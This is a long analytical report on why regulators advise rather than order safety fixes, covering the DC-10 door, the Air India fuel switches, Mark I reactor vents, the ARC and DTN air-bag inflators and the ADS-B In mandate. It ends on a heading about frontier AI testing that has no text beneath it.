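The FAA had written an airworthiness directive on the door but never released it. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the agency's western office was preparing the directive when the FAA's administrator and the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division spoke and agreed that it was unnecessary. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* identifies the two men as John Shaffer and Jackson McGowen and calls the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement". According to the FAA, the manufacturer offered to issue its service bulletins as "mandatory", and the agency accepted. But a manufacturer cannot compel airlines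 to comply, so the bulletins were still advice.

That summer, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage and doors, warned his superiors in a memo that doors would come open again and that the aircraft would usually be lost. Convair did not share the warning outside the company.

The bulletins covered the wiring, a port for inspecting the pins, and a support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. Many airlines made the changes. The NTSB knew about all three changes when it wrote to the FAA, but still asked for a better lock. McDonnell Douglas designed one, which it called a "closed loop" mechanism, and offered it to airlines as another optional change in an October 1973 bulletin.

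On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Orly airport in Paris for London. Its rear cargo door came off at about 11,000 feet, the floor collapsed and the pilots lost control. The aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people aboard. The sequence was almost the same as at Windsor. Investigators found the actuator about 19 millimetres short of full extension on the Windsor aircraft and 19.5 millimetres short on the Turkish one. The Turkish aircraft's floor was carrying more people, which helps explain why the damage was worse.

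McDonnell Douglas had delivered the Paris aircraft without the support plate, although its own records listed the plate as fitted. This makes it harder to say what a directive in 1972 would have achieved, because an airline that trusted the records might have concluded that it had already complied. But a directive would have given the airline and the Turkish authorities a legal reason to check, and they could have looked through the inspection port, though it was too small to give a good view. The French commission of inquiry thought that relying on bulletins had been a serious mistake. It recommended that authorities use directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

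Only a few days after the crash, the FAA sent airlines an order by telegram (on 6 March according to the NTSB, or 7 March according to the directive itself). The order made the three 1972 bulletins compulsory and required a check of the doors before every flight.

In *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974), the NTSB called this the FAA's "first mandatory action" on the door and complained that it fell short of the 1972 recommendation. A worker could still make a mistake that the closed-loop lock would have prevented. The FAA then ordered airlines to install that lock by 1 July 1974 (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes*, 1975). In a second directive, the FAA (1974) required new door markings and further wiring changes. The NTSB had told the FAA in February 1973 that even partial venting of the floor would help, but the FAA didn't order airlines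 to vent or strengthen wide-body aircraft floors until 1975.

The recommendation on the lock took about two years to become a binding fix, and the one on the floor took about three. The FAA had known about both problems throughout. It learned little about the engineering from the accident; the French commission found that the risks had already been evident after Windsor.

### The 2018 bulletin on fuel switches

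A 2018 information bulletin from the FAA is much harder to judge. On many Boeing aircraft, two switches beside the throttles control the flow of fuel to the engines. A pilot has to lift each switch over a stop to move it between "run" and "cutoff", which makes it hard to move one by accident. After airlines reported finding this locking feature disengaged on Boeing 737s, the FAA issued the bulletin, recommending inspections of several models, including the 787. It had decided the problem was not an unsafe condition, so it did not issue a directive.

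On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) found in a preliminary report a month later that both fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" just after take-off, which starved the engines of fuel. The report also mentioned the 2018 bulletin. Air India had told investigators that it did not carry out the inspections because they were only advisory, according to Fortune (2025) and Oneindia's *Not Just AAIB Findings, TAC Report Pointed At Fuel Supply Disruption* (2025).

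The official findings don't support the conclusion that a faulty lock caused the crash. The preliminary report did not establish why the switches had moved. In the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so (NDTV Profit, *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court*, 2026). Air India had replaced the unit containing the switches in 2023 for an unrelated reason, and nobody had reported a fault with the switches since.

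Later checks have made a mechanical explanation less likely. Soon after the preliminary report, India's aviation regulator ordered airlines to inspect the locks. Air India finished inspecting its Boeing aircraft within days and found "no issues", according to AP's *Air India says no issues in locking mechanism of fuel control switches* (2025). Those inspections covered the rest of the fleet, so they could not establish the condition of the aircraft that crashed. On 30 July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that the switches showed no defect, according to MiGFlug's *Air India’s Fuel Switch Passed Every Test* (2026).

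The AAIB's investigation of the Ahmedabad crash is still open. In June 2026 the AAIB repeated that its preliminary report was factual and did not assign blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* attributed the final report's delay at that point to continuing analysis of the engines. Saxena's *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe Into Ahmedabad Air India* (2026) reported that the government told India's Supreme Court on 18 November that the inquiry was nearly over, but the AAIB had not yet published its final report.

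The crash therefore can't show that the FAA should have issued a directive in 2018, but it does show how an airline may treat a bulletin. Air India was advised to make a simple check on a switch that can shut down an engine, and didn't make it because the check wasn't required. India's regulator would normally have made an FAA directive binding on Indian airlines.

The FAA's decision was defensible given what it knew. A disengaged lock makes an accidental movement easier, but someone or something still has to move the switch, and the agency knew of no accident the fault had caused. Oddly, the law gave it few options between advice and a binding order. Ordering airlines to inspect the switches and report what they found could have shown how common the fault was, but the FAA would first have had to conclude that the fault was dangerous. When India's regulator made the same inspection compulsory,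 its airlines reported back in about a week.

### Vents for Mark I reactors

More companies followed the advice in the NRC's letter about Mark I reactors than any other advice in this group. The Mark I is a containment that General Electric designed for its early boiling-water reactors. It is small for the reactor's power and relies on a pool of water to condense any steam that escapes. If the fuel melts, gas and steam can build up too fast for the pool to keep the pressure down, and the containment may leak or burst.

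A vent lets operators release the pressure deliberately. At many plants the existing route included sheet-metal ducts that could break inside the reactor building and fill it with steam, radioactive material and explosive hydrogen. In September 1989 the NRC wrote to the owners of Mark I plants, asking but not ordering them to install a "hardened" vent, a strong pipe leading outside. If an owner refused, NRC staff would assess whether the benefit at that plant justified the cost. The NRC had to find that it did before it could order the vent.

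The owners installed the vents or persuaded the NRC that their existing pipework was good enough. The bargaining models would predict this outcome, because the vent was fairly cheap and the NRC had told each owner what would follow a refusal. This outcome also spared the NRC from having to prove its case plant by plant.

The NRC had not set detailed binding requirements for the vents and did not routinely inspect them, so the designs varied in quality. Some had valves that operators might struggle to open without electricity or compressed air, both of which a plant may lose in a severe accident.

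In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where the damaged reactors had Mark I containments with hardened vents. Operators spent hours trying to open the vents in darkness and high radiation. Three reactors melted down, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. The main cause of the disaster was the loss of cooling, but the operators' difficulty showed that hardened vents could be hard to open when a plant lost power.

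A year later the NRC ordered the owners of American plants with Mark I or the similar Mark II containments to have reliable hardened vents that would work during a long loss of power. It relied on the "adequate protection" exception, so it did not have to show that the benefit justified the cost. In 2013 it replaced that order with a stricter one that also required the vents to work after the fuel has melted. NRC staff had recommended requiring filters to trap radioactive material in the vented gas, but the commission eventually decided against it.

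An order in 1989 might not have led to better vents. Few people were then planning for several reactors to lose all power for days, so the NRC might have written the same modest specification into an order. But an order would have come with inspections and a written standard, and either would have given the agency a chance to notice the unreliable designs before 2011. The NRC counted the letter as a success because the pipes were in place.

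### The ARC air-bag inflators

An air-bag inflator is a metal canister holding a chemical charge that produces gas in a crash. If the canister bursts, it throws metal fragments at the person the bag should protect. Inflators from ARC Automotive of Knoxville, Tennessee, have occasionally burst since 2009. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2015, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall*.

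In spring 2023 NHTSA asked ARC to recall 67 million inflators. ARC refused. In its reply, reported in TRT World's *More than 30 million US drivers at risk from dangerous airbag blast*, the company denied that there was a defect and said that nobody had found a common cause. It blamed the ruptures on random manufacturing errors, which carmakers had already dealt with by recalling the affected batches. It also argued that NHTSA had no authority to make a parts supplier carry out a recall, because that was the carmakers' job. NHTSA replied that both were responsible.

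ARC had already installed equipment on its assembly lines that could detect possible faults, finishing in January 2018. The inflators NHTSA wanted recalled were all made before then.

General Motors (GM) recalled a million vehicles in May 2023, after an inflator rupture injured a driver's face, but most other carmakers waited. NHTSA issued its initial decision that September and held a public meeting in October. In December the major carmakers opposed a recall, as did both inflator makers, ARC and Delphi, which had produced about 11 million of the inflators under licence from ARC.

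The agency tried again in the summer of 2024 with a supplemental initial decision. The NHTSA notice explains its evidence in more detail and covers the vehicles as well as the inflators, so that any order would reach every manufacturer involved. This addressed part of ARC's objection about authority. By then the proposed recall covered about 49 million vehicles from 13 carmakers, and the agency linked the inflators to one death and seven injuries in the United States, according to Insurance Journal.

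In December 2024 NHTSA put off a final decision, saying that "further investigation is warranted" after reading comments about manufacturing differences between the plants that had fitted the parts, Claims Journal reported. It planned to send more requests for information and might hold another round of public comment before deciding, according to Fortune (2024). The matter was still pending in 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026). More than three years after the first request, NHTSA has neither ordered the recall nor withdrawn its claim that the inflators are defective.

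Both sides have a reasonable argument. Eight casualties among 49 million vehicles is about one for every six million. Stellantis, the maker of Chrysler and Jeep, had 4.9 million of the vehicles and knew of one rupture, in 2009. Recalling all of them would mean replacing tens of millions of inflators that would almost certainly have worked, and mechanics can make mistakes when they replace air bags.

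Comparing casualties with all vehicles understates the risk, because an airbag inflator does nothing until there is a crash. Casualties should be compared with the number of inflators that have deployed. If the faults are random, as ARC says, nobody can identify the dangerous inflators in advance. That could justify recalling all of them or none, depending on how rare the fault is and how much risk one thinks a driver should accept from a safety device.

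### The DTN recall order

NHTSA moved far more quickly against another set of inflators, with markings that begin DTN60DB. The letters appear to refer to Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, a Chinese company. Repair shops had fitted most of these inflators in used cars whose original air bags had gone off in an earlier crash, and the inflators were probably imported illegally.

The first known death was in Dallas in May 2023. NHTSA published an alert about substandard replacement inflators in 2024 and opened a formal investigation on 21 October 2025, when it knew of eight ruptures. It issued an initial decision on 2 April 2026 and a final one, the first recall order in decades, on 29 April. By then it had confirmed twelve ruptures, which had killed ten drivers and severely injured two.

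| | ARC | DTN |
|---|---|---|
| Formal investigation opened | 2015 | October 2025 |
| Initial decision | September 2023 | April 2026 |
| Final decision | None | April 2026 |
| US casualties cited by NHTSA | 1 death, 7 injuries | 10 deaths, 2 severe injuries |
| Size of the recall | About 49 million vehicles | Unknown |
| Who opposed it | Two inflator makers and major carmakers | DTN |

DTN raised some of the same objections as ARC. It said that nobody could prove defective inflators had caused the accidents, since bad installation or another part might have been to blame, and that the inflators might be counterfeits. It pointed out that NHTSA had found at least five Chinese companies making substandard devices, according to Claims Journal's *US Bans Chinese Air Bag Components Tied to 10 Crash Deaths* (2026). NHTSA answered the first point with autopsy and police reports, one of which described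 a round metal object lodged in a driver's brain. It answered the second by saying that the law required it to find a defect in the part, whoever made it.

NHTSA also wrote that every DTN inflator known to have been in a crash had ruptured. The real failure rate is probably below 100%, because if an inflator had worked properly, nobody would have had much reason to look for the marking. But the rate is still plainly far higher than ARC's, because ordinary manufacturing errors can't explain twelve ruptures in under three years in replacement parts for a few models.

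The recall order, the first in decades, makes it illegal for anyone to sell or import the inflators. It also requires the manufacturer and any importers to notify owners and replace the parts, but NHTSA's *What to Know* says "a traditional recall is unlikely", because nobody has a list of the cars. Rambler's *Air bag inflator kills 11th person* (2026) reported that one of the inflators killed a driver in a Chevrolet Equinox in Dallas on 27 August 2026, four months after the order. The agency is now urging owners of used cars that have been in a crash since 2020 to have the air bags inspected, so for these owners the order has the same effect as another safety alert.

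### How well the reasons for advising hold up

A regulator that could order a fix but only advises it usually explains that the evidence is uncertain, advice is faster, the company might sue, or cooperation works better.

Uncertain evidence is a good reason to advise a fix rather than order one in the ARC case, and a fair one for the fuel switches, but it doesn't explain the DC-10 case. Within a month of Windsor, the NTSB had traced the failure to the door's design and asked for a specific remedy, and the FAA had written its own directive. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because further evidence about a rare fault usually comes from more accidents. Four of the ten DTN deaths that NHTSA cited in its order happened after it opened its investigation.

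Speed is a fairly weak reason to advise a fix rather than order it. McDonnell Douglas issued all three bulletins quickly, by 3 July 1972, but the FAA could have made them compulsory at once, as it did by telegram within days of the Paris crash. Advice probably did save time at the nuclear plants, where the NRC would otherwise have had to calculate costs and benefits for each reluctant owner.

An order can also be slow to take effect. In February 1989, a United Airlines Boeing 747 lost a cargo door over the Pacific, and nine people died. The FAA had ordered stronger locks the year before, after a door opened on another 747, but it gave airlines well over a year to fit them, and this aircraft did not have them yet. The NTSB cited the lack of timely action by Boeing and the FAA as a contributing factor, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*.

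The risk of litigation seems to have mattered a good deal at NHTSA. Its 2024 decision on ARC ran to more than 21,000 words, while its initial and final decisions on DTN were each just over 3,000. Sidley suggests that the DTN decisions could be short partly because the company was unlikely to contest them much in the United States. The agency also allowed only 15 days for public comment. The evidence against DTN was stronger, so fear of a lawsuit can't fully explain the difference. Still, if regulators prefer opponents who won't sue, they will tend to issue orders they can't enforce to companies that cannot or will not carry them out, and send only requests to the companies that could.

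Cooperation leads to more recalls than orders do. American manufacturers began 997 vehicle and equipment recalls in 2025. Sidley reports that 88% of them came without any involvement by NHTSA, and the other 12% followed an investigation but not an order. The law requires manufacturers to recall defective products even if nobody orders them to. But these figures don't show how many defects companies denied or never reported, and a single dispute like ARC's may involve more vehicles than hundreds of ordinary recalls.

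Whether a regulator can rely on cooperation depends on who has to do the work. A nuclear plant's owner could install a vent itself. McDonnell Douglas could promise a safer DC-10 door, but it needed dozens of airlines to fit the parts and its own factory to do the work it recorded as done. In March 1974 the FAA told the NTSB that it was inspecting the DC-10 fleet to make sure airlines were complying in full. The same inspections in 1973 could have found the missing plate on the Turkish aircraft.

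## How a recommendation becomes law, and whether it takes an accident

In February 2008, the NTSB began pressing the FAA to require aircraft to carry ADS-B In, the equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. The FAA could have required it at any time since then, but by November 2026 it still had not. Congress was by then close to forcing it to act, almost two years after a collision that the equipment might have prevented. Both agencies published most of their arguments, so readers can trace who held up the recommendation at each stage and why.

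ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's identity, position, altitude and velocity. Controllers and nearby aircraft with ADS-B In receive the signal. ADS-B In displays the traffic and can sound an alert. Ground stations can also relay the radar positions of aircraft that are not broadcasting, though in less detail.

### Transmitters in 2010, receivers later

In 2007 the FAA proposed to require ADS-B Out in busy airspace. The NTSB and the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, were among many who told the agency that most of the benefits would come from ADS-B In. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wanted ADS-B In to stay voluntary because most owners could not afford it.

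The FAA's final rule, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance--Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010), gave operators until 1 January 2020 to fit transmitters but did not require receivers (ADS-B In). The agency called a receiver mandate "premature" because nobody had substantiated the benefits of fitting every aircraft and the technical standards were still at an early stage. After complaints about cost, it also dropped stricter accuracy and antenna requirements that would have supported all the first uses of ADS-B In. It warned operators that an aircraft could comply with the rule and still be unable to take full advantage of a receiver.

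So the FAA stopped the recommendation at the first stage because it considered the benefits unproven. That was a fair objection in 2010, but the agency did not apply it as strictly to transmitters. Using a 3% discount rate, it estimated that the transmitter rule would cost $2.7 billion to $5.5 billion and bring $4.0 billion to $5.0 billion in benefits. In the worst case, costs would exceed benefits by about $1.5 billion. The FAA adopted the rule anyway, without a disaster to prompt it.

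The difference may be that the FAA itself gained from the transmitters. The transmitters gave controllers more accurate positions and let the agency retire many of its radars. A receiver mainly helps the pilot, and the aircraft's owner has to pay for it.

### Voluntary adoption after 2021

In 2019, two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people. Two years later, the NTSB issued six new recommendations to the FAA. One would have required tour operators to carry traffic-alerting systems that use ADS-B, with alerts that pilots can see and hear, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2021). Another covered all commuter and on-demand flights.

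The Air Current, an aviation news service, followed the correspondence. The FAA agreed that such systems contribute to safety but chose to encourage operators to install them voluntarily, because writing a rule could "take several years". In 2022 the board told the FAA that this was not enough. Almost a year and a half later, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more. It repeated this in 2024.

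The agency changed its reason for not making a rule. In 2010 it said the technology was immature, in 2021 it said a rule would be slow, and in its last replies it said no rule was needed. The argument about speed looks especially weak now, since a rule begun in 2021 could have taken five years and still been finished by 2026.

### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that the helicopter was flying without ADS-B Out because of security concerns. The jet's older collision-avoidance system worked correctly but gave the pilots no instruction to climb or descend, because its designers had disabled those instructions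 at low altitude.

In the NTSB's simulation of ADS-B In, the jet's crew would have heard an alert with the helicopter's direction and distance 59 seconds before the collision, and another at 35 seconds (NTSB, 2026). The helicopter's crew would have had 48 seconds' warning. Both crews would have known where to look, though they might still not have found the other aircraft in the dark. The controller never told the jet's pilots about the helicopter. He told the helicopter's crew about the jet about two minutes before the collision, and they replied that they had it in sight. When he asked again, about 20 seconds before the collision, they gave the same answer.

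The missing receivers were one of many weaknesses. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, the first cause the board listed was the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to the runway. At one point the route passed 75 feet below the path of landing aircraft. The board listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on collision avoidance as a contributing factor.

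The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, adopted in January 2026, made 50 recommendations. Thirty-three went to the FAA, eight to the Army, five to a military aviation policy board, and the other four to the Transportation Department, its inspector general and a standards body. In one of the 33, the NTSB asked the FAA to require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever it already required ADS-B Out.

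The FAA moved faster on procedures than on equipment. It took two steps that didn't require anyone to buy new equipment: in November 2025 it finished an audit of its helicopter charts for several large cities and the areas around them, and by May 2026 it had largely stopped letting controllers rely on pilots to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart by eye.

### Eleven unacceptable replies

The FAA published its replies to the 33 recommendations on 18 May 2026, the last day of the 90-day period. It said it had already dealt fully with seven and would deal with more than half by the end of 2027. On ADS-B In, it promised to start a rulemaking on "equipage and other operating requirements" but did not commit to requiring receivers. It added that new legislation might determine the timetable or the approach.

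In September the board classed 11 of the 33 replies as unacceptable. The reply on ADS-B In was among them because the FAA had not said whether it intended to require the equipment. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, also reported FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford's statement in July that the agency could go ahead on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

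The FAA was waiting for Congress to pass a bill on the same subject, but Congress was writing that bill because the FAA had not acted. An agency has good reasons to wait when Congress is legislating, since a rule finished a month before the law might have to be rewritten. The Army, which had far fewer recommendations to answer, agreed with seven of its eight, or at least with their intent.

### Two bills and one missing vote

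The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. It would require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is compulsory, as the NTSB had asked. In February 2026 the bill fell one vote short in the House, which voted on it under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. Most members voted for it, which would have been enough if the House's leaders had brought it up under the ordinary rules.

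The Pentagon had withdrawn its support for the bill over its requirements for military aircraft, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. Other opponents objected to the cost for airlines, and Sam Graves, the chairman of the House transportation committee, argued that the technology was not ready.

The House had its own bill, the ALERT Act. As first introduced, it would have required aircraft only to have technology "capable" of receiving ADS-B signals, which the NTSB pointed out is different from requiring a working receiver. In much of the busy airspace, the requirement applied only to aircraft with turbine engines, although piston-engined aircraft fly there too. The bill also exempted experimental aircraft and some older aircraft. The board acknowledged that other parts of the bill would carry out its recommendations, including one to limit flights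 scheduled at Reagan National in each half-hour.

In April the House passed a version of the ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10. It required military crews to broadcast their position except on sensitive missions. The Senate bill's main supporters, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, thought the House bill left out too much. Each chamber had passed a bill that the other would not accept. In July the NTSB's chairwoman complained that "we are no closer today" to closing many of the gaps (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). Congress went into its August recess without a compromise.

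On 17 November 2026 Cruz and Cantwell announced an agreement in principle at an event the victims' families had organised outside the Capitol. Under it, airliners, business jets and private aircraft would need ADS-B In wherever they already need ADS-B Out. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the military provisions were still under negotiation. Cruz said he had to settle some details with the House Armed Services Committee.

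The bill had not become law by 20 November. Jerry Moran, who chairs the Senate's aviation subcommittee, said he would not be surprised if it was delayed until 2027 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*). This Congress ends at the start of January, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Of the board's 50 recommendations, 47 were still open.

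A law would not put receivers in cockpits immediately either, because the FAA would still have to write the detailed rule. In 2024, for example, Congress gave the agency four months to propose a rule on long-distance drone flights. The proposal came about eleven months late, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, and the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version since July 2026. Owners would then need time to install the equipment. The Senate's bill gave them until 31 December 2031, so even if the final law keeps that date, the recommendation will have taken almost 24 years to carry out.

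### The objections on cost and technology

Graves called ADS-B "an emerging technology" and said there were still barriers to fitting ADS-B In to the 5,500 commercial aircraft in the air at any moment. He wanted a mandate that could be scaled up and would not tie aviation to a single technology. Some commenters on the 2010 rule had worried that traffic displays might confuse or distract pilots, or lead them to look out of the window less.

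"Emerging" is a poor description of ADS-B itself. AVweb pointed out that controllers in Bethel, Alaska, began using it on 1 January 2001. Graves had a better case on retrofits, because an airliner's displays and warnings have to work together, and a badly designed traffic alert could interrupt a pilot at the wrong moment during a landing. That risk is a stronger reason to test each installation and allow several years for the work than to leave the equipment optional.

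The NTSB answered that pilots cannot reliably see and avoid other aircraft, and that receivers would make an immediate difference, especially near airports. It also relied on the simulated alerts. The simulation is good evidence about one collision, but it can't show how many others the equipment would prevent, which the cost argument depends on.

To reduce the cost, the Senate's bill allowed the FAA to accept cheaper equipment, including portable receivers, for private aircraft weighing less than 12,500 pounds, according to *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026), UA.News' summary of a report by the aviation site AeroTime. Some light military aircraft could use the same option, according to ALPA's campaign page, *Safety First & Always*.

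### How the arithmetic defeats a mandate

The FAA could not use an airworthiness directive to require ADS-B In, because nothing is wrong with an aircraft that lacks it. The agency would have to write an ordinary operating rule instead. Since the 1980s, presidents have required agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, and a White House office reviews the estimates.

The benefit of a safety device is roughly the number of accidents it will prevent multiplied by the loss in each. To compare lives with dollars, the Transportation Department has recently valued each death prevented at about $13 million.

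Suppose a country has 100,000 aircraft and fitting each with a traffic display costs $20,000, for a total of $2 billion. The displays last 20 years. Analysts expect a collision that kills 70 people once every 25 years, and think the displays would prevent half of such collisions. At $13 million per death, plus $90 million for wreckage and other losses, each collision costs $1 billion. The displays would save 1/25 × 1/2 × $1 billion = $20 million a year, or $400 million over their lifetime. The rule would cost five times as much as it saved.

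| Assumptions | Cost | Benefit over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.0 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Collisions twice as likely | $2.0 billion | $0.80 billion |
| 80,000 light aircraft use $1,000 portable receivers | $0.48 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Portable receivers, and the equipment also prevents two deaths a year in small collisions | $0.48 billion | $0.92 billion |

(Discounting future benefits at 3% a year would reduce the figures in the last column by about a quarter.)

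A disaster changes the cost-benefit result very little. If analysts had assumed one collision every 25 years and doubled that rate after seeing one, the mandate would still cost two and a half times its benefits. Using cheaper portable receivers in light aircraft makes a much bigger difference, as long as they work about as well as installed ones. So does counting the small collisions, like the one near Ketchikan, that never make national news.

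The probability of a collision is the least certain number in the calculation. With one such collision in several decades, an analyst could defend a rate of one in 20 years or one in 60. Opponents of the rule can choose the lower rate, and supporters the higher one, without saying anything false. Safety advocates go to Congress when an agency refuses to act partly because Congress can ignore the calculation.

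### Four other warnings

The delay in requiring ADS-B In is not unusual. American investigators had identified the four other hazards in the table well before anyone adopted a rule.

| Hazard | Official warning | Accident that drew attention to it | Binding rule | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains without automatic train control | 1970 | Chatsworth, California, September 2008: 25 killed | Statute, October 2008 | December 2020 |
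| DOT-111 tank cars | 1991 | Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, July 2013: 47 killed | May 2015 | Due May 2029 |
| Amphibious passenger boats | 2002 | Branson, Missouri, July 2018: 17 killed | Statute, December 2022 | Interim measures from 2023 |
| Combustible dust | 2006 | Port Wentworth, Georgia, February 2008: 14 killed | No general standard | None |
| Aircraft without ADS-B In | 2008 | Washington, January 2025: 67 killed | None by 20 November 2026 | End of 2031 under the Senate's bill |

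Positive train control stops a train automatically if the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast. The NTSB first asked for automatic control after a collision in Darien, Connecticut, killed four people in 1969. At Chatsworth, a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal and hit a freight train. Thirty-four days later, the President signed a law requiring positive train control.

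The statute then required the Federal Railroad Administration to write a rule that the agency estimated would cost about twenty times its safety benefits. The first deadline was the end of 2015, but the railways were not ready and Congress extended it, eventually to 2020 for some. In May 2015 a train derailed in Philadelphia on a curve where the system was not yet working, killing eight people.

The DOT-111 is a tank car with a fairly thin shell that tends to puncture in a derailment. The NTSB reported its weaknesses in 1991 and recommended improvements in 2012, after burning ethanol killed a woman at a level crossing in Illinois. An unattended train of crude oil then rolled downhill into the centre of Lac-Mégantic and exploded. Less than two years later, the United States and Canada jointly announced new standards. The industry had already adopted a stronger design for new cars in 2011,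 so much of the dispute was about the thousands of old ones. Congress set different phase-out deadlines for different cargoes, and a DOT-111 may carry some flammable liquids until 2029.

In 1999 an amphibious tour boat sank in Arkansas and 13 people drowned, some of them trapped under its canopy. In 2002 the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to require that these boats have enough built-in flotation to stay afloat when flooded and, until they did, that their canopies be removed. The Coast Guard relied on guidance instead. In 2018 another boat of the same type, also with a canopy, sank in a storm at Branson. Congress then took more than four years to pass a provision, as part of a large defence bill, although there were few such boats and removing a canopy is cheap.

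Fine dust from sugar, wood, plastic or metal can explode when it hangs in the air near a spark. The CSB counted 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 people, and in 2006 it asked OSHA to write a general standard. Fifteen months later, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth. The House passed a bill that would have forced OSHA to write the standard, but the Senate never voted on it. OSHA began work on a rule in 2009 and dropped it in 2017. The agency has relied on inspections and on rules that cover parts of the problem, including a 1987 standard for grain elevators.

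### Whether accidents cause rules

Both chambers had passed rail safety bills dealing with train control before the Chatsworth crash, so the crash didn't start the process that led to the train-control law. It probably brought agreement forward and made the requirement harder to weaken. The case looks like the clearest example of an accident causing a law because the law came so soon after the crash, but 34 days would hardly have been long enough to write such a law from the beginning.

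Political scientists call an accident like this a focusing event. It draws attention to an existing proposal and makes opposing it more embarrassing. The effect wears off, so it helps to have a bill ready.

An accident is not enough to produce a binding rule. Most of these warnings came from accident investigations, so asking whether a rule needs an accident is slightly misleading. The first amphibious boat disaster killed almost as many people as the second, but the recommendations on boats led to a rule only after the second. Dust explosions killed workers before and after the CSB's recommendation, and even the later deaths did not lead to a rule.

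The five cases also say little about how often warnings fail, because each is well known for the disaster that followed. Suppose investigators issue 200 warnings, and that recipients act on 140 and ignore 60. A disaster follows six of the ignored warnings and one of the others. Anyone who starts from the seven disasters will find an ignored warning behind six of them, or 86%, although recipients ignored only 30% of the warnings. (The disasters would still be good evidence that ignoring a warning is dangerous. In this example it makes a disaster about 14 times as likely.)

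Rules that came without a disaster are easy to find. The FAA issues hundreds of airworthiness directives in a typical year, many because a mechanic found a crack or a manufacturer's test went badly, and few people outside aviation hear of them. The transmitter rule of 2010 also came without a disaster. In 2022, Congress made cybersecurity a condition of approval for medical devices, although no hacker was publicly known to have killed a patient through one. Rules requiring power stations to prepare for winter were already being drafted when the Texas blackout happened in 2021.

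Car accidents, by contrast, are frequent and mostly small. In 2007 NHTSA required electronic stability control on new cars, estimating that it would eventually save between 5,300 and 9,600 lives a year. Because the device would save so many lives and cost little more than $100, the rule easily passed the cost-benefit test, and the case for it did not depend on any single crash. Congress had ordered the agency in 2005 to act on rollovers, but NHTSA could have justified the rule on these figures without that order.

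A rule requiring rear-view cameras was harder to pass. NHTSA estimated that the cameras would cost more than the benefits it could express in money. Parents whose children had been killed by reversing cars campaigned for a law, and Congress passed one in 2008, named after a two-year-old boy. NHTSA missed the deadline for the rule, a group of parents and safety organisations sued it, and it issued the rule in 2014. New cars have had to have the cameras since 2018. The children had died in separate accidents, so the parents' campaign created the pressure for a law that a single disaster creates in other cases.

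### What separates the cases

Whether a recommendation becomes law seems to depend most on whether a specific remedy is available. A legislator can name train control, a stronger tank car, flotation or a traffic display in a bill, and an inspector can check for it. Combustible dust has no such remedy, because a sugar refinery, a sawmill and a metal-powder plant need different ventilation, cleaning and equipment. A general standard therefore has to be either vague or very long, and many industries have a reason to oppose it. OSHA did regulate grain elevators, which are similar to one another, but only ten years after a series of explosions in 1977.

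Organised families can keep a subject before Congress after newspapers lose interest. They helped to obtain the camera rule, and the families of the Washington victims have lobbied for ADS-B In since the crash. The relatives of workers killed by dust explosions also campaigned, and the chairman of the House labour committee sponsored their bill, but the Senate did not pass it.

Retrofit costs seem to affect when owners comply more than whether a rule passes. Train control was by far the most expensive of these remedies relative to its benefits, yet it became law fastest. The boats were among the cheapest to alter, and that law took over four years. Owners of equipment that is expensive to change usually get long deadlines, as the railways and tank-car owners did. The stability control and camera rules applied only to new cars, which avoided retrofit costs but left older cars unchanged.

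Five disasters and a few other rules are too small a sample to rank these influences reliably, and the influences affect one another. A sponsor is more likely to come forward if the remedy is simple, and families are more likely to organise if they can ask for something specific. The ADS-B In bill proposed a simple remedy, had the support of determined families and sponsors from both parties, and passed the Senate with no votes against. But unlike the other four cases, it also faced opposition from the Pentagon, and it fell one vote short after the Pentagon withdrew its support.

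## Known gaps in testing frontier AI and what followed when they were reported

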